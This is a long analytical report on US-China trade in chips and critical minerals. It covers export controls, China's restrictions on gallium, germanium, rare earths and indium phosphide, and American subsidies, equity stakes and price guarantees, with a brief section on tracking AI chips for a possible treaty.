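China's expectations can be put in a simple model. Suppose that developing a substitute costs C, being cut off without one costs L, and China thinks that the probability of a cut-off is p. Developing the substitute pays when

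pL > C.

If a domestic substitute costs an extra 100 billion yuan and a cutoff would cause 500 billion yuan in losses, the substitute is worthwhile once the risk of a cutoff exceeds 20 percent. Before the ZTE ban, Chinese companies might reasonably have put that risk at about 5 percent and bought the foreign product. After the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei, few would have put it below 20 percent. Washington could lower the perceived risk by promising restraint, as in Clayton and colleagues' model, but BIS can change its rules almost overnight, so the promise would be hard to believe.

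In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner examined another effect of expectations. In his model, two countries that expect to clash again consider how a concession now will affect the next dispute. Governments are therefore most eager to sanction adversaries, but adversaries are the least willing to concede. Allies concede more readily because they worry less that the concession will be used against them later. The model suggests that controls are better suited to delaying China than to changing its policies.

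The choice in 2026 also differs from the one in 2018 because China has already decided to replace American technology, so lifting the controls would not bring back its earlier complacency. Industry sources quoted by Global Times call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. Chinese state media have an obvious reason to say so, but if they are right, the main drawback of denial, that it encourages Chinese substitutes, has already taken effect in etching and deposition. In lithography, however, Chinese factories can still buy many ASML machines, and a wider ban would give domestic toolmakers customers they don't have now.

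### Would a second supply chain make AI harder to govern?

How soon China replaces foreign suppliers also matters because, if governments ever agreed to limit the development of dangerous AI systems, they would need to know who had the chips to train them. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, describes such an agreement in *The Closing Window* (2026). Countries would prohibit training runs above a certain size, gather large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory.

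Such tracking is feasible because few factories make advanced chips and they depend on few suppliers of HBM and EUV machines, so inspectors could watch a handful of sites. They would have many more to watch if production spread to many countries and companies, and Barnett rates the loss of the ability to track production as difficult to reverse. New chip production would still be easier to track than chips already sold.

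Governments may not have much time to build the necessary tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 technical ways to monitor or restrict AI chips. One of the most useful for checking a treaty is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that records how much computing it does. An estimate cited in the paper is that such a device would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to get into enough chips, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. In the earlier example, denial brought China's replacement forward from year 10 to year 6. On this estimate, the meters would be in enough chips before year 10, but they would be there before year 6 only if development took less than two years.

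Supporters of controls can reply that denial keeps advanced chips concentrated in the meantime, when AI may be changing fastest. A Chinese supply chain could also be quite concentrated. SMIC is currently China's only foundry for 7 nm-class chips, so the Chinese government could easily track their production if it wanted to. But limiting the world's supply of AI chips would be politically harder, because the United States and its allies could no longer do it by themselves.

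An agreement to restrain AI would probably need China's consent. If China made its own chips, it would have more to offer in such an agreement and less to lose by refusing to join.

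## Which supplies can China withhold from the United States?

American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, but they depend on China for many of the materials and parts used with them. These range from obscure metals that fill a few lorries a year to ordinary goods, such as circuit boards, that China makes in huge quantities. The table gives rough estimates of China's share of each supply and how long it would take to replace most of it.

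| Supply | China's share | Use in AI hardware or weapons | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary production | Radar, power converters, lasers | 5 years or more |
| Germanium | 69% of primary supply | Optical fibre, infrared sights | About 5 years |
| Rare earths | 60% of mining, 90% of refining | Magnets, lasers, protective coatings | 2–5 years |
| Rare-earth magnets | 94% of manufacture | Motors in missiles, robots and chipmaking machines | 3–5 years |
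| Indium phosphide wafers | 70% of indium, up to half of wafers | Lasers that link AI servers | 2–3 years |
| Optical modules | Over half | Turn electrical signals into light | 1–2 years |
| Circuit boards | Over half | Carry chips in servers and weapons | 1–3 years |
| Older chips | About a third of capacity | Power supply and control | Months, or 2–3 years if factories are full |

Gallium compounds handle high voltages and frequencies better than silicon, which makes them valuable in military radar. According to *Gallium*, a U.S. Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026), gallium has no effective substitute in many defence uses. Germanium is a weaker chokepoint because Belgium and Canada also supply it, and because a special glass can replace it in some infrared lenses, though the maker has to redesign the lens.

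Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. The strongest magnets contain neodymium, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them strong when they get hot. These magnets move the fins of missiles, the joints of robots and the wafer stages in lithography machines, so a cut-off could also affect ASML. Another rare earth, yttrium, lines the inside of etching machines. Without the lining, plasma wears away the chamber walls and specks fall onto the wafers.

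Indium phosphide, the material in Emcore's laser chips, matters most for AI data centres. Moving from 800-gigabit to 1.6-terabit links almost doubles the amount each optical module needs, according to 张. Chen and Mo (2026) report in *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* that AXT, a Californian company, and Sumitomo Electric of Japan make almost 80 percent of the wafers. But AXT makes most of its wafers in China, so Chinese export law applies to them, as it did to chips from the Dutch company Nexperia.

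China would find it harder to exploit its lead in finished optical modules. Its two biggest makers, Innolight and Eoptolink, sell mainly to American customers, buy signal-processing chips from the American firms Broadcom and Marvell, and have factories in Thailand. An export ban would hurt two of China's most successful technology companies, and the United States could retaliate by blocking sales of the chips.

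Circuit boards and older chips have many suppliers outside China. The American share of world circuit-board production has fallen from about 30 percent in 2000 to about 4 percent, but Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Thailand also make boards. Boards for AI servers would be the hardest to replace quickly, since they can have more than 20 layers and take months to approve. In a 2024 survey by the U.S. Commerce Department, about two-thirds of the products that companies reported on contained chips from Chinese foundries, though these were a small share of the chips inside. As with Nexperia, a sudden ban could stop factories for weeks or months while buyers tested alternatives.

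### Why refining matters more than ore

Gallium is not especially scarce. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of it. American companies used 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, and that much is present in

19 / 0.00005 = 380,000 tonnes

of bauxite, less than a thousandth of what the world mines each year. Even if a plant recovered only a third of the gallium, ore would not be the limit. The difficulty is that nobody mines bauxite for its gallium. An alumina refinery dissolves the bauxite in caustic soda, and gallium builds up in the liquid as the refinery reuses it. A company that wants the gallium has to add equipment to a refinery that exists for another purpose. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987.

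Rare earths, by contrast, are difficult because they are hard to separate from one another. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes it with an oily solvent that takes up slightly more of one element than of its neighbour. Then it lets the two liquids settle apart and repeats the mixing and settling. If each stage multiplies the ratio of one element to the other by 1.5, a mixture that starts with equal amounts needs at least 18 stages to reach 99.9 percent purity, a ratio of 999 to 1. That is for two elements under ideal conditions, and ores contain a dozen or more. A full refinery therefore needs hundreds of tanks, and staff who can keep them all in balance. Many ores also contain radioactive thorium or uranium, which has to be stored safely.

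The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, second only to China's 270,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026). But it produces very little refined dysprosium or terbium. China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to separate the heavier rare earths, including these two, and even ore from Myanmar goes to China for processing. In 2023 China also banned exports of its refining technology, so foreign competitors have to develop much of that knowledge themselves.

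### Did the state build these positions?

China's lead in gallium is mostly a by-product of its aluminium industry, which the state supported heavily. In *Measuring Distortions in International Markets* (2019), the OECD estimated that 17 large aluminium companies around the world received up to $70 billion in support between 2013 and 2017. Much of it was cheap credit from Chinese state banks. This money helped create a gallium monopoly, whether or not anyone planned one. As Chinese output grew and prices fell, Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped primary gallium production between 2013 and 2016.

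Geology explains more of China's lead in rare earths. The huge Bayan Obo mine in Inner Mongolia produces both rare earths and iron ore, which spreads the cost of digging across the two. Clays in southern China are unusually rich in the heavier rare earths, which miners can wash out with a salt solution. Chinese chemists also improved the separation process in the 1970s. The government gave exporters tax rebates from 1985 and tolerated pollution that few rich countries would have allowed. The American mine at Mountain Pass in California, once the world's largest rare earth mine, closed in 2002 after wastewater leaks and years of low prices.

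Some of the magnet industry came to China through a purchase. In 1995 General Motors sold Magnequench, its magnet subsidiary in Indiana, to a group that included two Chinese companies with state ties. CFIUS allowed the sale, and over the next decade the owners closed the Indiana factories and moved production to China.

Low prices have protected China's position since then. In 2010 China cut its export quotas for rare earths by about 40 percent, and some prices rose more than tenfold. Investors reopened the Mountain Pass mine, but prices collapsed and its owner went bankrupt in 2015. Buyers had learned to use less of the expensive elements, and smugglers were getting large quantities out of China, so the collapse doesn't prove that Beijing set out to ruin a competitor.

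State support contributed much less to China's position in circuit boards and indium phosphide. Taiwanese, Japanese and American companies moved board-making to China because labour was cheap and electronics assemblers were nearby. AXT moved its indium phosphide production there to save money. State funds, including the Big Fund, paid for many of the factories that make older types of chip, but the huge number of Chinese companies that use these chips would have attracted factories anyway.

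### From licences to bans

China copied much of the American system of export control. A 2020 law lets the commerce ministry require licences for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. If a factory in Ohio orders magnets from Ningbo, the Chinese exporter has to submit the contract, a technical description and a statement of who will use the magnets and for what. The ministry has 45 working days to decide, and can pause that period if it asks for more information. It can therefore reduce exports by processing applications slowly, without refusing any.

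| Began | What China restricted | What other governments had just done | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, to all countries: licence | Dutch controls on lithography machines | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States: ban | American controls on high-bandwidth memory | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
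| December 2024 | All dual-use goods for American military users: ban | The same controls | In force |
| February 2025 | Indium phosphide, to all countries: licence | New American tariffs | In force |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and their magnets, to all countries: licence | Much larger American tariffs | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and rare-earth products made abroad: licence | The Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

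China says these measures protect national security and prevent the spread of weapons. They also appear to be retaliatory, because China announced each one within about ten days of a foreign restriction or tariff. The earlier restrictions on gallium and germanium caused little trouble outside a few specialised industries, but the magnets that China restricted in April 2025 go into almost every car.

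The October 2025 rules would have gone much further by claiming authority over certain magnets and other rare-earth products made in other countries, much as the United States does over foreign chipmaking machines. A German magnet, for example, would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25 percent. The ministry also planned to review each sale intended for making chips at 14 nm or below, and to refuse sales to foreign military users.

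China probably could not have enforced such a rule. Its officials would have had to trace small amounts of dysprosium through thousands of foreign factories, and China has less experience than the United States in punishing foreign companies. But few foreign magnet makers would have risked breaking the rule, because they could have lost their supply of refined dysprosium.

### What happened to prices, shipments and factories

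China's 2024 ban on gallium exports to the United States did not stop the metal from arriving. Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 tonnes in 2025, although the ban was in force for most of that year. Much of the supply came from Canada and Japan, which mainly recycle gallium from factory scrap. Traders can also resell Chinese metal through other countries. Reuters found evidence that this happened with antimony, which the ban also covered. American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the months after the ban.

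Prices took longer to respond. Chinese gallium rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. The licensing rules required a named final user for every shipment, which made it hard for foreign traders to rebuild their stocks, as USGS's *Gallium* (2025) explains. By September 2026 gallium and germanium cost nine to ten times as much outside China as when the controls began, according to 观察者网's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), a Chinese news report. The cost formula for a cut-off gives a similar result. With an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing 99 percent of supply multiplies the cost by

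(1 − 0.99)^(−1/2) = 10.

The match is partly luck, since China never stopped exporting entirely and demand from AI was rising at the same time.

The danger for American gallium users is that they may find none for sale at all, and at the end of 2025 they held only about nine weeks' supply of the metal. They can afford a higher price, because even at ten times the old price, gallium is cheap compared with what it goes into. American demand in 2025 was roughly 70 tonnes, counting both the metal and the gallium in 110 tonnes of imported gallium arsenide wafers, which are nearly half gallium by weight. At $3,000 a kilogram, that gallium would cost about $210 million, or a fiftieth of the price of one advanced chip plant.

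Germanium shipments fell more clearly. China exported 36.7 tonnes of the metal in the first nine months of 2023 but only 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025. But imports of germanium dioxide, mostly from Belgium and Canada, rose by more than half, so the total germanium imported in both forms fell by only a quarter.

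The April 2025 controls did the fastest damage. By May, China's magnet exports were down about three-quarters from a year earlier. Ford stopped a Chicago car factory for a week that month because it had run out of magnets, and several European suppliers shut production lines. Carmakers had kept small stocks because magnets had always been easy to buy, and many had not known which of their suppliers' parts contained Chinese magnets. Exports recovered over the summer after Washington and Beijing reached an agreement.

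Yttrium was the scarcest material in 2026. By November a tonne of yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*). China sent the United States about 60 tonnes in March, none in May or June, and some again in July. Two North American makers of protective coatings had to pause part of their production, and one turned away smaller customers to save its stock for jet-engine makers. Further down the supply chain, two Japanese companies, the memory maker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI, said their production was unaffected. They may have larger stocks, or the shortage may not have reached them yet.

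For indium phosphide, the effect of the controls is harder to separate from that of the AI boom. AXT received no export permits from February until late June 2025, and its indium phosphide revenue was $3.6 million in the second quarter of that year. A year later it was $30.7 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. The controls clearly held back sales in the spring of 2025. By August 2026 China had eased some of them, but *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) still described a severe shortage, so demand had probably become the larger cause of the shortage.

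Chen and Mo report that a six-inch wafer costs $5,000, 250 percent more than before the controls. If a wafer yielded 10,000 working lasers (an invented figure), the increase would add about 36 cents to the cost of each. As with gallium, buyers worry much more about getting the material than about its price. Wang (2026) reports in *InP supply crunch leaves South Korea exposed* that the American laser maker Coherent is paying AXT $22.3 million in advance to reserve three years of capacity. Coherent's chief executive joined President Trump's delegation to Beijing in May 2026, partly to raise the delays in export licences. China approved a new batch of exports later that month.

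### What the truce covers

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. In November, China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. A year later the two sides were still negotiating a lasting deal, so China extended both of its suspensions by only two months. Without another extension, the October rules will return after 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the gallium ban will return after 27 January. China also continued to suspend its ban on dual-use sales to 16 listed American organisations, though exporters must still apply for a licence for each sale.

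The truce left the older licensing rules in place, so it did almost nothing for American buyers of gallium. Chinese customs data show no gallium metal going to the United States between June 2023 and late 2026. AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026) reports that China approved the first shipment, of less than a tonne, only around the time of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. The United States consumes that much gallium in less than three weeks.

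Buyers of rare earths did better. In late 2025, China began issuing selected exporters general licences, which cover repeated shipments to the same customer (Johnston, 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*). But supply remained unpredictable. In May 2026, Reuters reported that a large American company with both civilian and military business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get Chinese export licences.

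China's ban on exports to American military users never lapsed, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. A company that makes engines for both airliners and fighters therefore has to persuade Chinese officials that none of the yttrium it buys will go into the fighters. The ban also reduces civilian trade because some Chinese suppliers refuse to ship even with a licence, fearing punishment if the buyer resells the material to a banned user. It is less clear how much the ban has reduced weapons production, since neither arms makers nor the Pentagon publish their stocks.

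Beijing has also used export licences to ask for something in return. In October 2026 the commerce ministry said it was ready to keep approving rare-earth exports to Europe and hoped European governments would help Chinese companies get licences of their own. When American negotiators raised rare-earth supplies in a call the next month, the Chinese side changed the subject to recent American restrictions on China.

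### Whose chokepoints do more damage?

The two countries' chokepoints work at very different speeds. The table compares them using the estimates above and the earlier sections' estimates for American and allied technology.

| Supply withheld | Time until serious harm | Time to replace | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese magnets and heavy rare earths | Weeks to months | 2–5 years | Moderate, through resale |
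| Chinese gallium | Months | 5 years or more | Easy in small amounts |
| Indium phosphide wafers from China | Months | 2–3 years | Hard, because few firms make them |
| American AI chips | Immediate for new data centres, none for existing ones | Several years for equal quality and quantity | Easy by the thousand, hard by the hundred thousand |
| American chip-design software | A year or more | About 10 years | Moderate, since old copies keep working |
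| EUV machines | Years, by blocking better chips | Over 10 years | Almost impossible |
| Parts and service for DUV machines | Months | 6 years or more | Hard |

In 2025, Chinese magnet controls stopped car factories within about two months because factories use up magnets every day. The American restriction on chip-design software that summer did little direct harm because chip designers could keep using the software they already had. The United States could probably do comparable damage only by cutting off parts and service for the foreign machines in Chinese chip factories, and it would need Dutch and Japanese help to do so thoroughly.

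American restrictions stay effective longer than Chinese ones. A country can build a rare-earth refinery in a few years if it accepts the cost and the pollution, because the chemistry is well understood. China has spent far longer trying to make an advanced lithography machine. China therefore has the advantage in a dispute that lasts a few months, while the United States and its allies have it in one that lasts a decade.

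Whether American or Chinese buyers can evade export controls more easily depends on the good. Gallium is easy to smuggle because a year's supply of the metal for the United States would fit in one lorry, and nobody can tell by looking at refined metal which country it came from. An EUV machine is much harder to smuggle because it weighs more than 150 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install it. Chinese companies can still get access to AI chips by renting them abroad, an option American missile makers don't have for dysprosium.

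China also gives up less money than the United States when it restricts exports. American imports of gallium metal were worth only about $15 million in 2025, while Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in a single quarter. But China faces the same long-term problem as Washington, since each restriction gives foreign customers a reason to pay for another supplier. S&P Global expects eight announced projects to raise gallium supply outside China to 386 tonnes by 2030, though buyers outside China would still need China for about 65 percent of their gallium. The Australian miner Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028, and USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026.

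Those projects can fail if China starts selling freely again. S&P Global puts the shortage of gallium outside China at about 678 tonnes at the end of 2026. China produced around 900 tonnes in 2025 but could have made 1,600, so its idle plants alone could fill the gap. A foreign company that spends years building a gallium plant might open it just as the price falls by 90%, and few private lenders will accept that risk.

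## Can American public money remove these dependencies?

A government can take on risks that private lenders refuse. A gallium plant that loses money in most years may still be worth having if it keeps radar factories open during an embargo, but its owner can't charge the public for that protection. Since 2022 the United States has heavily subsidised chip factories. Since 2025 it has also bought shares in chip and mining companies and guaranteed one of them a minimum price for its products.

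### What each instrument corrects

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or tax credit | Building costs more than it does abroad | Little help if prices fall after the plant opens |
| Loan | Private lenders want safer or faster repayment | The borrower owes interest before it has steady sales |
| Equity stake | A company needs money it may never be able to repay | The government may favour the company it owns |
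| Guaranteed minimum price | A dominant rival can push prices below cost | Taxpayers' costs rise as prices fall |
| Stockpile | Supplies can stop long before a replacement is ready | It runs out, and is expensive to fill during a shortage |
| Tariff | Imports undercut American producers | American buyers pay more, and exporters get no help |

A grant can fail if it doesn't address the problem that stops a project, such as low prices. The Pentagon gave Jervois a grant for the only primary cobalt mine in the United States, but the company stopped work there when cobalt prices were low. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, use the case to explain why the Pentagon later offered a rare-earth producer a guaranteed price.

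Tariffs and guaranteed prices can both protect a producer, but different people pay. Suppose an American magnet costs $60 to make and a Chinese one sells for $40. A 50 percent tariff closes the gap, and American motor makers pay $20 more for each magnet while their foreign competitors still pay $40. If the government pays the American producer $20 a magnet instead, taxpayers bear the cost and the motor makers stay competitive.

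### What the CHIPS Act has built

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised nearly $53 billion for chips, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). About $39 billion of this was for manufacturing. Companies that build chip plants also get a tax credit, which Congress raised from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. The credit on a $20 billion plant is worth $7 billion, more than the $6.6 billion in grants that TSMC won for its first three Arizona plants combined.

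TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4 nm chips and is supplying Apple with 100 million of them in a year (AppleInsider, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the Arizona business made a healthy profit on revenue of more than NT$40 billion (about $1.3 billion), according to a Taiwanese news report (何, *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*, 2026). That revenue was only about 3 percent of TSMC's total. The plant's technology is also two generations behind the 2 nm process that TSMC now uses in Taiwan.

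The next plants are still some way off. TSMC planned to start moving machines into the second, which will make 3 nm chips, in late 2026 and into the third in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). It began building a fifth on 4 December 2026 but has given no production date (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*). At the ceremony, President Trump put the company's total commitment at $365 billion, while TSMC said it was still $265 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*).

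Intel began making chips in Arizona in 2025 with its 18A process, which competes with TSMC's 2 nm process. The chips are mostly for Intel's own products. Samsung delayed its plant in Taylor, Texas, for lack of customers until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this the subsidies caused. TSMC's grants equal 2.5 percent of what it now plans to spend in Arizona, and it made its original $12 billion pledge two years before the Act. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, credited both American demand and government support for the latest expansion, according to *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026). The threat of tariffs on imported chips gave TSMC another reason to build. The tax credit probably influences the timing, since the 2025 law requires companies to start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify.

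An AI processor made in Phoenix still needs Dutch lithography machines, mostly Korean memory and, in many cases, packaging in Taiwan. TSMC has started work on its first American packaging plant, and Amkor and SK Hynix plan to open theirs in 2028. The four largest chipmakers won about $25 billion in CHIPS grants, while Amkor and SK Hynix won less than $1 billion for packaging. Chinese officials also started with the most visible part of the supply chain, putting most of the first phase of the Big Fund into factories and very little into suppliers.

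### Intel's grants become shares

In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department 433.3 million new shares in return for $8.87 billion that the government had already promised the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), $5.7 billion of this was unpaid CHIPS funding and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The average price was $20.47 a share, about a sixth below the market price, and the stake came to 9.9 percent of the company. Intel had previously received another $2.2 billion in grants without giving up any shares.

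Intel's original grants had conditions, although Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that taxpayers should get something for money they were going to hand over anyway. Intel was supposed to receive the grants as it built and equipped its plants. The new agreement released it from most of those duties outside Secure Enclave. It also removed the government's right to claw money back or share in certain profits, according to Converge Digest. As a shareholder, the government gains when Intel's shares rise, even if the company never finishes its Ohio factory, which it has postponed until at least 2030.

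The stake also gives officials little control over Intel. They must vote with its board on most matters, except where a proposal would damage the company's relationship with the government. But the deal does discourage Intel from giving up its foundry business, which could one day replace some of what TSMC does. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51 percent within five years, the government can buy 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. If the shares were trading at $40, the government would gain $4.8 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

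By January 2026, Intel's shares were worth more than twice what the government had paid. That is a good return for taxpayers, but it doesn't show that the deal made the United States less dependent on TSMC. To reduce that dependence, Intel's foundry needs large outside customers, who care mainly about yields and delivery. The government's $8.87 billion investment would not pay for even one advanced plant.

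Government ownership could even deter some customers. Intel, which makes 76 percent of its sales outside the United States, warned investors that foreign governments might impose new restrictions on a company partly owned by Washington. It also warned that a court, Congress or a later administration could decide that the deal was unlawful.

### A price floor for rare earths

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California. Together with a warrant (a right to buy more shares), that stock could give the Pentagon 15 percent of the company. The Pentagon also lent MP $150 million to separate heavy rare earths and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

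The guarantee covers NdPr, the mixture of neodymium and praseodymium that goes into strong magnets. If the market price is p dollars a kilogram, the government pays

max(110 − p, 0).

At a price of $60, it pays $50. The next table assumes MP produces 4,000 tonnes a year, roughly its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

| Market price per kg | Government pays | MP receives in total | Government's annual cost |
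|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $80 | $110 | $320 million |
| $60 | $50 | $110 | $200 million |
| $100 | $10 | $110 | $40 million |
| $130 | Nothing, and receives $6 | $124 | Gain of $24 million |

The last row applies only after MP's planned magnet factory reaches its target capacity. The government then receives 30 percent of any amount by which the price exceeds $110, according to Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* (2026).

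Kannan and colleagues estimate that MP's production costs were $50–60 a kilogram when it signed the deal. Without the guarantee, MP would roughly break even at a price of $60 and lose $10–20 a kilogram at $40. With it, MP earns at least $50 a kilogram at either price. Low prices bankrupted the mine's previous owner, but Chinese producers can no longer bankrupt MP by selling cheaply. They sell more than ten times as much NdPr as MP does, so they would lose more than ten dollars in revenue for each dollar that a price cut costs the American government. But Chinese magnet makers would gain most of that revenue through lower prices, so China as a whole would lose much less.

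MP still has reasons to run its business well. It keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs, and because the government bases its payments on a benchmark price, MP also keeps anything a customer pays above that benchmark. The guarantee covers material that MP stockpiles, so the mine can keep operating even when it has no buyers.

MP sold NdPr for $59 a kilogram in the third quarter of 2025, just before the guarantee began, according to *MP Materials Q3 2025 slides*. The government then owed MP $51.0 million for the fourth quarter, as MP Materials (2026) reported, and $42.3 million for the first quarter of 2026. By late 2026 the price had risen to about $100 a kilogram. MP expected the government to pay about $8 a kilogram on sales of 1,000 tonnes, or $8 million for the quarter, according to *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026).

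The Pentagon has also promised that for ten years it will buy, or find buyers for, everything a new magnet factory in Texas makes. It guarantees the factory $140 million a year in earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, rising by 2 percent annually (Project Blue, *MP Materials and the US Department of Defence partner*). In return, it gets the next $30 million of earnings and half of anything above $170 million. If the factory earned $200 million in its first full year, the Pentagon would receive $45 million.

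The new factory should open in late 2028 and raise MP's capacity from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. American demand, including magnets inside imported goods, already exceeded 16,000 tonnes in 2020. MP's first small shipments to General Motors were not due until the last quarter of 2026.

Heavy rare earths will be a harder problem. Kannan and colleagues calculate that Mountain Pass, even after expansion, would yield less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium a year, while 10,000 tonnes of magnets could require 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. MP expected to begin commercial production of dysprosium and terbium at the end of 2026, and plans to supplement its own ore with recycled magnets and material from other mines. Almost all suitable clay mines now operating are in China and Myanmar.

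MP Materials' shares have been a less reliable investment than Intel's. They doubled to $63 within two weeks of the announcement, but closed at $36.09 on 16 November 2026, according to Earnings Feed's *MP Materials Corp*. That is 20 percent above the $30.03 at which the Pentagon can buy more shares (Adamas Intelligence's *MP Materials announces transformational partnership with the US Department of Defense*). A 20 percent gain on $400 million would be $80 million, less than the price guarantee cost in its first six months.

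### Loans and stockpiles

The $150 million loan to MP was the first from the Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to lend to companies in fields that private investors neglect. A 2025 law gave the office $500 million to cover the expected cost of up to $100 billion in loans. Those figures imply that the government will lose only half a cent on each dollar it lends. If the loss were ten cents, which seems more realistic for new mines and refineries, $500 million would support only $5 billion in loans.

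In February 2026 President Trump announced Project Vault, a mineral stockpile funded by a $10 billion loan from the government's Export-Import Bank and nearly $2 billion of private money. Manufacturers that join pay fees, agree to buy materials later at a set price, and can draw on the stock in a shortage.

A stockpile is especially useful for a material like gallium, which is compact and slow to replace. At the earlier estimate of American demand, 70 tonnes a year, a five-year supply would cost about $1 billion at $3,000 a kilogram. The same supply would have cost $84 million in June 2023, before China's controls. Buying it all now would also worsen the shortage, because the quantity equals about half of the estimated shortfall outside China. Stockpiling is less useful for AI processors, which are nearly obsolete after five years.

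New production will take longer but can last. In January 2026 the Pentagon agreed to invest $150 million in Atlantic Alumina, which runs the last alumina refinery in the United States, to add equipment for recovering gallium. The equipment is meant to produce up to 50 tonnes a year, about 70 percent of estimated American demand. The $150 million is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $20 billion chip plant.

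### Money and supplies from allies

In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration that commits its signatories to cooperate on supplies for AI, from minerals to data centres. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore, and India joined in February 2026. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, attended the first meeting but did not sign then. The declaration is not binding, so it does not guarantee supplies to any signatory.

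Trade deals have produced larger commitments. In 2025, South Korea promised $350 billion of investment, including $200 billion in cash. It will pay no more than $20 billion of the cash a year, so the full amount will take at least ten years to arrive. *US chip investment push puts ownership at center* (Wang, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Korea was close to choosing the first project and Washington was pressing for more Korean chip plants.

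In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and that its government would guarantee another $250 billion of credit. The investment figure overlaps with TSMC's own plans, so adding the two would double-count some of the money. The deal also lets a Taiwanese company that is building an American plant import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special chip tariff. Once the plant opens, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

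### How does this compare with China's guidance funds?

| | China's guidance funds | American state investment |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 4.76 trillion yuan raised by early 2020 | About $53 billion under the CHIPS Act, tax credits, and a few large stakes |
| Selection | Fund managers choose within official priorities | Officials negotiate with individual companies |
| Discipline | Profit shares for managers, weakened by guarantees and official interference | Contract terms, which differ greatly between deals |
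| Exit | Funds normally close after seven to ten years | No general deadline for selling |
| Political risk | Competing cities, corruption investigations | Changes of president, lawsuits, favouritism |

China's funds spread their money among thousands of companies, and often several companies develop the same product. This wastes money but provides some insurance against failure. The United States has backed a single company in some fields, which makes each choice matter more. The Intel deal is an unsettling precedent for how Washington makes such choices. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China.

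Neither country has found a good way to combine strategic aims with financial discipline. The economist Barry Naughton, quoted in American Affairs' *Guiding Finance*, says the Big Fund aimed for a 5 percent return but had to split into a commercial part and a strategic part that sought no return. The MP deal handles this conflict better in one respect, because the government pays for a defined product and leaves the company to find the cheapest way to make it. Intel's agreement has no comparable test of success.

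Washington can sell its Intel shares from August 2026, but only in offerings to many investors. Nothing obliges it to sell. A future president may want to keep a profitable stake, or may keep an unprofitable one to avoid admitting the loss. But after rescuing General Motors in 2009, the government did eventually sell its stake, at a loss of about $10 billion.

### Is Washington right to copy Beijing?

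Supporters of state investment argue that the United States needs it more than China does. American Affairs points out that American venture capital works well for software and drugs, but its investors have little patience for hardware that needs expensive factories. It calls China's funds inefficient but capable of achieving their aims, citing an OECD study that links government equity to new Chinese chip plants. The MP deal also attracted private money quickly. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion in loans, and within a week Apple made its own $500 million deal with the company.

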